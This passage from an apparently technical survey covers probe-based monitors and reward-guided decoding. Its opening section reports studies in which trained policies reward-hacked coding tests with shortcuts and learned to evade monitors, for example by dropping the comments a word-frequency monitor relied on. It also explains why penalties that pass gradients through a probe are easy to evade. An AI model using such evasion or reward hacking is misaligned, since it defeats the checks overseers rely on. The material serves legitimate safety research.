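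Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with Gemma-3-1B, which they trained to respond to toxic online comments. They trained linear probes on the average hidden state of a response at layer 20, using labels from a text-based toxicity classifier. In one experiment, the starting model wrote five responses to each comment, either the text classifier or the probes ranked them by toxicity, and DPO then trained the model to prefer the least toxic response over the most toxic. In the other, they added a penalty for high probe scores to ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments.

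| Training method | Toxic responses afterwards | AUC, probes used in training | AUC, probes kept out of training | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with text classifier | 11% | not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning without penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 to 0.958 | 0.943 to 0.947 | 0.957 to 0.973 |

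The fine-tuning penalty weakened the probes it used, and retrained probes recovered the lost accuracy, as in the example with two numbers. This method is especially open to evasion because the gradient passes through the probe and specifies exactly how to change the model's hidden states. It also did little good, since the share of toxic responses rose from 22% before fine-tuning to 35% after.

DPO reduced toxicity from 23% without weakening the probes much. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer some responses over others encourages the model to preserve the features that separate them. A simpler explanation is that the probes scored only the starting model's responses, so training never rewarded the model for disguising its hidden states as they changed. Neither explanation accounts for the lower AUCs after DPO with the text classifier. The experiment used one random seed and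 measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so some of these differences may be noise.

*HACKTRACE* provides a stronger test, because its probe read the hidden states of the policy as it changed. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the reward

1 if the visible tests pass, otherwise 0, minus λ × the monitor's score,

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength of the penalty. GPT-5.4 then judged which passing solutions contained shortcuts, so a policy that fooled only the probe would still have been caught. These results are for a version of the monitor that uses a learned weighting of the tokens, with 16 random seeds per setting.

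| λ | Reward for cheating that passes and gets the maximum monitor score | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The weak penalty, with λ at 0.5, could fail even with a perfect probe, because cheating that the monitor detects with certainty still earns more than an honest attempt that fails the tests, which earns about 0. With a strong penalty, cheating became rare and stayed rare. In longer runs with λ at 10, 0.8% of passing solutions between steps 260 and 360 contained shortcuts. But honest code can also be wrong. Across the strong-penalty runs, 27% to 32% of attempts passed the visible tests without cheating, and only 16% to 17% of attempts also passed a hidden set of tests.

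A policy can learn to evade a penalty based on the text of its files. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy against a monitor that used word frequencies in the final code. By step 240, the monitor's AUC on that policy's solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, and 46% of passing solutions contained shortcuts. The monitor had relied on comments, and the policy had largely stopped writing them. Hidden states weren't the only defence, though, because a policy trained against the 22 simple file features didn't learn to evade them in 240 steps.

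A probe's design may also affect how easily a model learns to evade it. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner, in which reinforcement learning taught models to evade standard linear probes but not probes that took the maximum over tokens or used attention to weight them. The monitors in *HACKTRACE* and the probes in *Features as Rewards* use similar designs, so simpler probes may not share their resistance to evasion. Prasad and colleagues accept that with more training a model could learn to evade their probes even when a frozen model supplies the hidden states, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test attacks designed to defeat their monitor.

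Developers can guard against evasion by keeping a second monitor out of the policy's training. When the policy in *HACKTRACE* learned to evade the word-frequency monitor, an activation monitor that was not used in its reward still flagged 96% of the shortcuts.

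## Scoring a response before it is finished

Scoring a response while a model is writing it can change what the model writes next, as well as flag problems. In reward-guided decoding, the model's weights stay fixed and a scorer adjusts the probability of each candidate next token. This is "real-time" in that it keeps pace with a single response.

### How a score steers the next token

At each step, the decoder gives every candidate token the probability

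base probability × exp(score / β) / (the sum of the same product over all candidates).

The base probability comes from the policy, and the score rates the prefix with that token added. The score is divided by β, so a smaller β strengthens the guidance. Some papers multiply the score by β instead, which reverses the effect.

Suppose the policy is answering the earlier question about South Africa and has written "The president is".

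| Next token | Base probability | Score | Probability at β = 2 | Probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob | 60% | 0 | 43.9% | 7.2% |
| currently | 30% | 1 | 36.2% | 26.8% |
| Cyril | 10% | 2 | 19.9% | 66.0% |

For "Cyril" at β = 0.5, the product is 0.1 × exp(4), or 5.46, and the three products add up to 8.28. The policy's most probable token stays the most probable under weak guidance, but strong guidance moves another token ahead of it. If all three tokens had the same score, the exponentials would cancel and the base probabilities wouldn't change.

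*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the formula as an imitation of RLHF. At its optimum, training with a KL penalty would give each complete response a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward / β). Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because normalizing them requires a sum over every possible response. At a single step, the sum covers only the vocabulary, and decoders often limit it to the ten most likely tokens.

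Guided decoding suits developers who lack the resources for reinforcement learning, or who want to switch reward models without retraining the policy. But generating each response takes more compute, and the reward model has to score unfinished text.

### Why an ordinary reward model misjudges prefixes

The training loss of a standard reward model depends only on its scores for finished responses. Rashid and colleagues proved that such a model can fit its training data perfectly and still give prefixes arbitrary scores. In their extreme example, every prefix scores 0 and only the finished response gets its proper score. That model would rank finished responses correctly, but guided decoding with it would leave the policy's probabilities unchanged until the last token.

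Real reward models do slightly better than that. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with both responses cut to the same length. Ordinary reward models gave the preferred response's opening the higher score in about 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing. No scorer could reach 100%, because a better response can have a worse opening, or the same one. Even on full responses, reward models' scores don't always match the labels.

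*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reported more encouraging results from a smaller test. It divided each response to 50 HH-RLHF prompts into four blocks and compared the reward model's score after each block with its score for the finished response. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The rank correlation after the first block was 0.42, so about 71% of pairs of responses were already in their final order, assuming no ties.

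The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because three-quarters of the text is already written by then. The scores are least informative at the start, when a decoder has the most options. The paper also doesn't say whether the correlations compare responses to the same prompt. If they pool different prompts, they partly measure which prompts tend to get high scores, and that can't help a decoder choose between two continuations of one response.

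### Training on prefixes, and a counterexample

In 2024, Rashid and colleagues proposed training the reward model directly on prefixes. They cut the preferred and rejected responses to the same length, label the preferred response's prefix as the better one, and repeat this for every length. They reuse the full responses' labels because people would find it hard to compare prefixes. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores would show how often responses that start with one beat responses that start with the other.

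A year later, several of the same researchers showed how this can go wrong, using a dataset with only three comparisons (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*). Three of the four responses, including the best one, start with opening A, and the other starts with opening B.

| Winner | Winner's opening | Loser | Loser's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | A | Response 2 | B |
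| Response 2 | B | Response 3 | A |
| Response 2 | B | Response 4 | A |

Opening A wins one in three comparisons with opening B, so training pushes its score 0.69 below B's. At β = 1, guidance then halves the odds of A relative to B, although only A can lead to the best response. A scores low because many of its continuations in the dataset happened to be bad.

Experiments on this remedy have had mixed results. Xie and colleagues trained a scorer on prefixes with inherited labels and no further safeguard. With Llama-3-8B as the policy, it did worse than an ordinary reward model in all six search methods they tested. In Rashid and colleagues' 2025 results, prefix training did slightly better than an ordinary reward model on both summaries and dialogue, but the differences were within the margin of error.

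### What a prefix score should estimate

The quality of a prefix depends entirely on the responses it can lead to, so its score should estimate the value of its continuations. Deciding which continuations to count is difficult. In the example above, "currently" could lead to either name. If the policy would continue with "Jacob" six times as often as with "Cyril", the average value of "currently" is 2/7, or 0.29, but its best continuation is worth 2.

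An earlier method called Controlled Decoding scores a prefix by the average reward of the continuations the policy would write. The 2025 paper gives another example of the problem with this. One opening leads half the time to a response worth 6 and half the time to one worth −6, while a second opening always leads to a response worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the decoder avoids the only opening that can reach 6. Rashid and colleagues conclude that a prefix should have the value of its best possible continuation, however unlikely the policy is to write it.

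Scoring an opening by its best continuation overrates it if the policy would almost never write that continuation. Suppose the response worth 6 has a base probability of 1% and the policy otherwise writes the one worth −6. With strong guidance (β = 1), accurate scores later in the response would still steer the policy to the response worth 6 more than 99% of the time. With weak guidance (β = 10), they would do so only 3% of the time, so choosing the opening for its best ending would usually be a mistake.

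The formula for complete responses implies a compromise. To produce whole responses with the right probabilities one token at a time, a decoder needs

prefix score = β × log(the average of exp(reward / β) over the policy's continuations).

The best continuations dominate this average when β is small, and the result approaches the ordinary average as β grows. For the opening that leads equally often to 6 or −6, the score is 5.3 at β = 1, 4.6 at β = 2 and 1.7 at β = 10. This opening beats the safe one, worth 4, only when β is small enough for the guidance to steer the policy away from the bad ending. Computing the average exactly would require evaluating every continuation, so practical scorers have to approximate it.

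### Four repairs compared

FaRMA (Rashid et al., 2025) is a faster scorer trained on best continuations. SP-PRM (Xie et al.) keeps the inherited labels but filters them. AdaSearch (Quamar et al.) scores blocks of text instead of single tokens. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) scores tokens using the policy's hidden states.

| Method | How it scores unfinished text | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
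| FaRMA (February 2025) | Rates all possible next tokens at once, by their best continuation | One scorer call per token | Average reward of 2.05 on summaries, against 1.46 with an ordinary reward model |
| SP-PRM (June 2025) | Learns from prefixes on which a second reward model agrees with the label | That of the search method it joins, plus training | GPT-4 win-or-tie rate up by 1.7 to 4.7 points with Llama-3-8B |
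| AdaSearch (October 2025) | Uses an existing reward model after each block | As many tokens as best-of-30 | Beat best-of-30 in 31 of 32 comparisons |
| SyRuP (July 2026) | Adds a small head to the policy and compares its predictions with and without the developer's instructions | 2.18 times the usual time per token | Judge's score of 3.95 out of 5, against 3.74 for the best rival |

The results come from different tasks and judges, so they can't rank the four methods.

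### One call instead of ten

An ordinary reward model has to process the prefix again with each candidate token appended, so ten candidates require ten calls. FaRMA uses the architecture of a language model, which outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary, so it processes the prefix once to score every possible next token.

Its training alternates between two losses. The Bradley-Terry loss teaches it to rank finished responses. The other loss pushes the score of each prefix towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. Applying this second loss at every position passes the value of the best ending back to the start of the response, much as Q-learning does in other kinds of reinforcement learning. The single-call design makes the training practical, because finding the maximum would otherwise take a separate call for every token in the vocabulary.

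These results come from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model summarising 100 Reddit posts. The rewards come from a separate reward model that was not used for guidance.

| Method | Model calls per summary | Time for 100 summaries | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | not reported | 2 min | 0.98 |
| Ordinary reward model | 657 | 32 min | 1.46 |
| Trained on prefixes | 642 | 31 min | 1.56 |
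| Controlled Decoding | 663 | 29 min | 1.15 |
| CARDS | 338 | 17 min | 1.73 |
| FaRMA | 107 | 5 min | 2.05 |
| Policy trained with PPO | not reported | 2 min | 2.05 |

CARDS writes a segment at a time and rejects segments that score below a threshold, so it makes few calls to the reward model but many to the policy. On dialogue, CARDS scored 1.92 and FaRMA 1.80, a difference well within the margin of error. But CARDS wrote nearly the same answer every time, with an average word overlap (ROUGE-L) of 0.86 among ten responses to one prompt, compared with 0.24 for FaRMA.

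FaRMA's design saves a lot of time, but the gain in quality is less certain. Its lead over the prefix-trained scorer is about twice the standard error on summaries and smaller than the standard error on 50 dialogue prompts. Learning from a maximum also has a known weakness, which is that the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten tokens are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 1.5 too high on average. In theory, FaRMA never undervalues the best opening if it has unlimited data, but this guarantee may not hold in practice because FaRMA takes its maximum over the whole vocabulary.

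### Filtering the labels

SP-PRM starts with the inherited labels and cuts each pair of responses at random lengths. A second, usually larger reward model scores both openings. If the rejected response's opening scores higher, SP-PRM leaves the pair out of training. The remaining pairs get more weight when their scores are further apart. A pair with a gap of 2 has nearly twice the weight of one with a gap of 0.1.

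This is a simple way to account for a label's reliability, but a wide gap measures confidence rather than accuracy. The second model is an ordinary reward model that was not trained on prefixes, so the filter depends on the kind of score that SP-PRM was designed to fix. If the second model agreed with the label as rarely as the models in Xie and colleagues' own test did, the filter would discard over 40% of the pairs cut at 5 tokens.

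The stated goal is also too strict. Xie and colleagues want a scorer that, whenever one response is better than another, rates its opening at least as high as the other's opening of the same length. Suppose the best and worst of three responses start with A and the middle one starts with B. Then A must score at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, so their scores must be equal. Most short openings can lead to both very good and very bad responses, so a scorer that met the goal would give nearly all of them the same score and provide no guidance. The proof that such a scorer leads the search to the best response does not account for these ties.

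SP-PRM was only partly successful. After training, the scorers preferred the right opening in up to about 65% of pairs when the openings were 50 tokens long. The table gives the share of GSM8K problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solved.

| Search method | Ordinary reward model | SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 61.5% | not applicable |
| Adjusting each token's probability | 55.0% | 61.0% |
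| Beam search, one token at a time | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Beam search, several tokens at a time | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 finished responses | 70.5% | 72.5% |

Beam search keeps several prefixes and extends the best ones. Adjusting token probabilities with an ordinary reward model made the policy perform worse than it did with no guidance, and SP-PRM only restored it to about its original performance. Accuracy rose as the scorer judged longer pieces of text. SP-PRM also improved the choice among 16 finished responses, which involves no prefixes, so part of its benefit probably came from the extra training data.

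### Searching block by block

AdaSearch avoids scoring the shortest prefixes by generating text in blocks, which are 32 tokens long for most tasks. It samples several versions of each block, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. It usually samples many versions of the first block and fewer of later ones, for example 64, 32, 16 and 8. In this example it generates 120 blocks, or 3,840 tokens, the same number as in 30 complete responses of 128 tokens.

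GPT-4.1 compared the results with the policy's unguided responses. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rates were as follows.

| Method | HH-RLHF | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-30 | 68.7% | 62.7% |
| Blocks, more versions late | 72.0% | 65.0% |
| Blocks, 30 versions each | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| Blocks, more versions early | 78.0% | 77.0% |

Sampling 30 versions of every block already produced most of the gain over best-of-30, although Quamar and colleagues emphasise the benefit of concentrating on the opening. The correlation of 0.51 helps explain this result. If the scores were normally distributed, choosing the best of 30 first blocks would raise the expected final score by about 1.0 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 for the best of 64.

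The GSM8K figures come from GPT-4.1 choosing the better of two solutions, so they don't measure accuracy directly. GPT-4.1 was instructed to favour correct answers, but also to strongly prefer longer, more detailed solutions when both were correct, and to choose a winner even when both were wrong. A method could therefore gain by lengthening its answers without solving more problems.

Search methods that use the same amount of computation can also differ in how strongly they optimise. By the usual formula, best-of-30 has a KL divergence of 2.4 from the policy, while choosing the best of 30 at each of four blocks can raise this to 9.7 for the same number of tokens. This larger divergence is why block search uses its computation more effectively, but it also takes the search further into the range where a reward model's errors start to matter.

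### A scorer inside the policy

SyRuP addresses a narrower task, making a model follow its system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives it). Like R2M, it uses a cross-attention module to read the policy's last-layer hidden states, but the policy never changes. The module compares the prefix with the system prompt and scores each of the ten most likely next tokens. SyRuP adds a second signal, how much more likely the policy is to produce a token with the system prompt than with a neutral one, which requires running the policy twice.

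Its closest rival is GenARM, which trains a second language model on preferences and adds that model's next-token scores to the policy's. These results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GPT-4o-mini judging how well the responses followed the system prompt.

| Method | Time per token | Peak memory | Judge's score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 1.00× | 2.9 GB | 3.25 |
| SyRuP, learned scores only | 1.04× | 3.1 GB | 3.43 |
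| SyRuP, prompt comparison only | 2.02× | 3.0 GB | 3.68 |
| SyRuP, both | 2.18× | 3.1 GB | 3.95 |
| GenARM | 2.80× | 6.4 GB | 3.74 |
| Ordinary reward model on each token | 5.13× | 10.2 GB | 3.19 |

DeAL, which writes out continuations before scoring them, took 16.83 times as long as generating without guidance. SyRuP's learned scorer adds almost no time, but it performs worse than GenARM when used alone. SyRuP's comparison of prompts contributes more than the scorer and accounts for most of the added time.

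SyRuP's lead over GenARM shrank to 0.7 points when a program checked whether responses obeyed explicit instructions, with averages of 59.2% and 58.5% over three policies. SyRuP did much better than GenARM when a user's instructions conflicted with the system prompt over several turns, scoring 25.0% against 9.6%.

SyRuP doesn't fully solve the prefix problem. In training, it scores a response by averaging its token scores, and the loss depends only on that average. Token scores of 3, 0 and 0 therefore fit the data as well as 1, 1 and 1, although they would steer decoding differently. Kim and colleagues also found that weighting the learned scores too heavily made responses worse, and they warn that a policy may choose high-scoring tokens even when they make the response less fluent or relevant.

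### Guidance for diffusion language models

Diffusion language models begin with a response made entirely of blanks and fill them in over many steps, starting with the tokens they are most confident about rather than working from left to right. To guide one, a decoder roughly fills in the remaining blanks, scores the resulting draft with a reward model, and calculates how changing each token would affect the score. The reward model therefore always scores a full-length text, although early on much of it is guesswork.

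Each new token changes the draft, so the straightforward method runs the reward model forwards and backwards once per token. Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *FastGuide*, found that this is mostly unnecessary. FastGuide chooses a group of blanks that the language model can predict confidently and calculates the guidance once for the whole group. After filling each blank, it updates the language model's own predictions and postpones any token that has become uncertain.

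The language model's predictions need updating because tokens chosen separately may not fit together. When a response had to expand "CPA" to "Certified Public Accountant", filling several blanks at once worked without guidance but failed with it. In a wider test, guidance raised the share of prompts with at least one clashing pair of tokens from 58% to 90%.

FastGuide was up to 4.4 times faster than guiding one token at a time and got similar reward-model scores, which shows that the shortcut preserves the effect of the guidance. The scores don't show whether people would think better of the guided responses.

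### When more search makes answers worse

Gao and colleagues showed with their best-of-N curve that over-optimisation doesn't require training. A larger N gives the search more chances to find a response that the reward model overrates. If 1% of a policy's responses exploit such an error and score higher than any good response, best-of-N with N = 100 will select one of them about 63% of the time.

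| Responses sampled (N) | Chance that best-of-N picks an overrated one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 47.4% |
| 512 | 99.4% |

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) observed this decline with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a public reward model. On GSM8K, accuracy rose to 79.3% as N increased, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BBH-Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

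Their remedy is a form of pessimism, the idea behind the uncertainty penalties for ensembles, but it needs only one reward model. They train a small network to predict the hidden state that the reward model computes for a response at one of its layers. The training data are ordinary responses from the policy, with no labels. The network learns to predict these well and does worse on unusual responses, so its error serves as a warning that the reward model may be on unfamiliar ground. Best-of-N then chooses the response with the highest

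score − λ × prediction error.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which costs about as much to compute as the score itself.

| Selection rule | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BBH-Hard, best N | BBH-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
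| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline, including on MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, even though the network had learned only from GSM8K responses. Predicting the reward model's hidden states also mattered. When the network instead learned to predict a random network's output, which is a standard way to detect novelty, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

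But the penalty for unusual responses, used alone, beat the reward model on all three tasks and beat the combination on two. Without the reward model's score, the rule picks the response most typical of the policy. That works when the policy's typical answer is right, as it often is in school mathematics. It can't help when the policy makes the same mistake most of the time, and in creative writing it could reject the most original response. The results are therefore stronger evidence for avoiding unusual responses than for this way of correcting a reward model. Most of them come from one small policy and one reward model.

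Yu and colleagues applied the penalty to finished responses. Block search could also subtract it from each block's score before choosing which version to keep. The network would first have to be trained on prefixes, since one trained only on complete responses might score every unfinished text as unusual.
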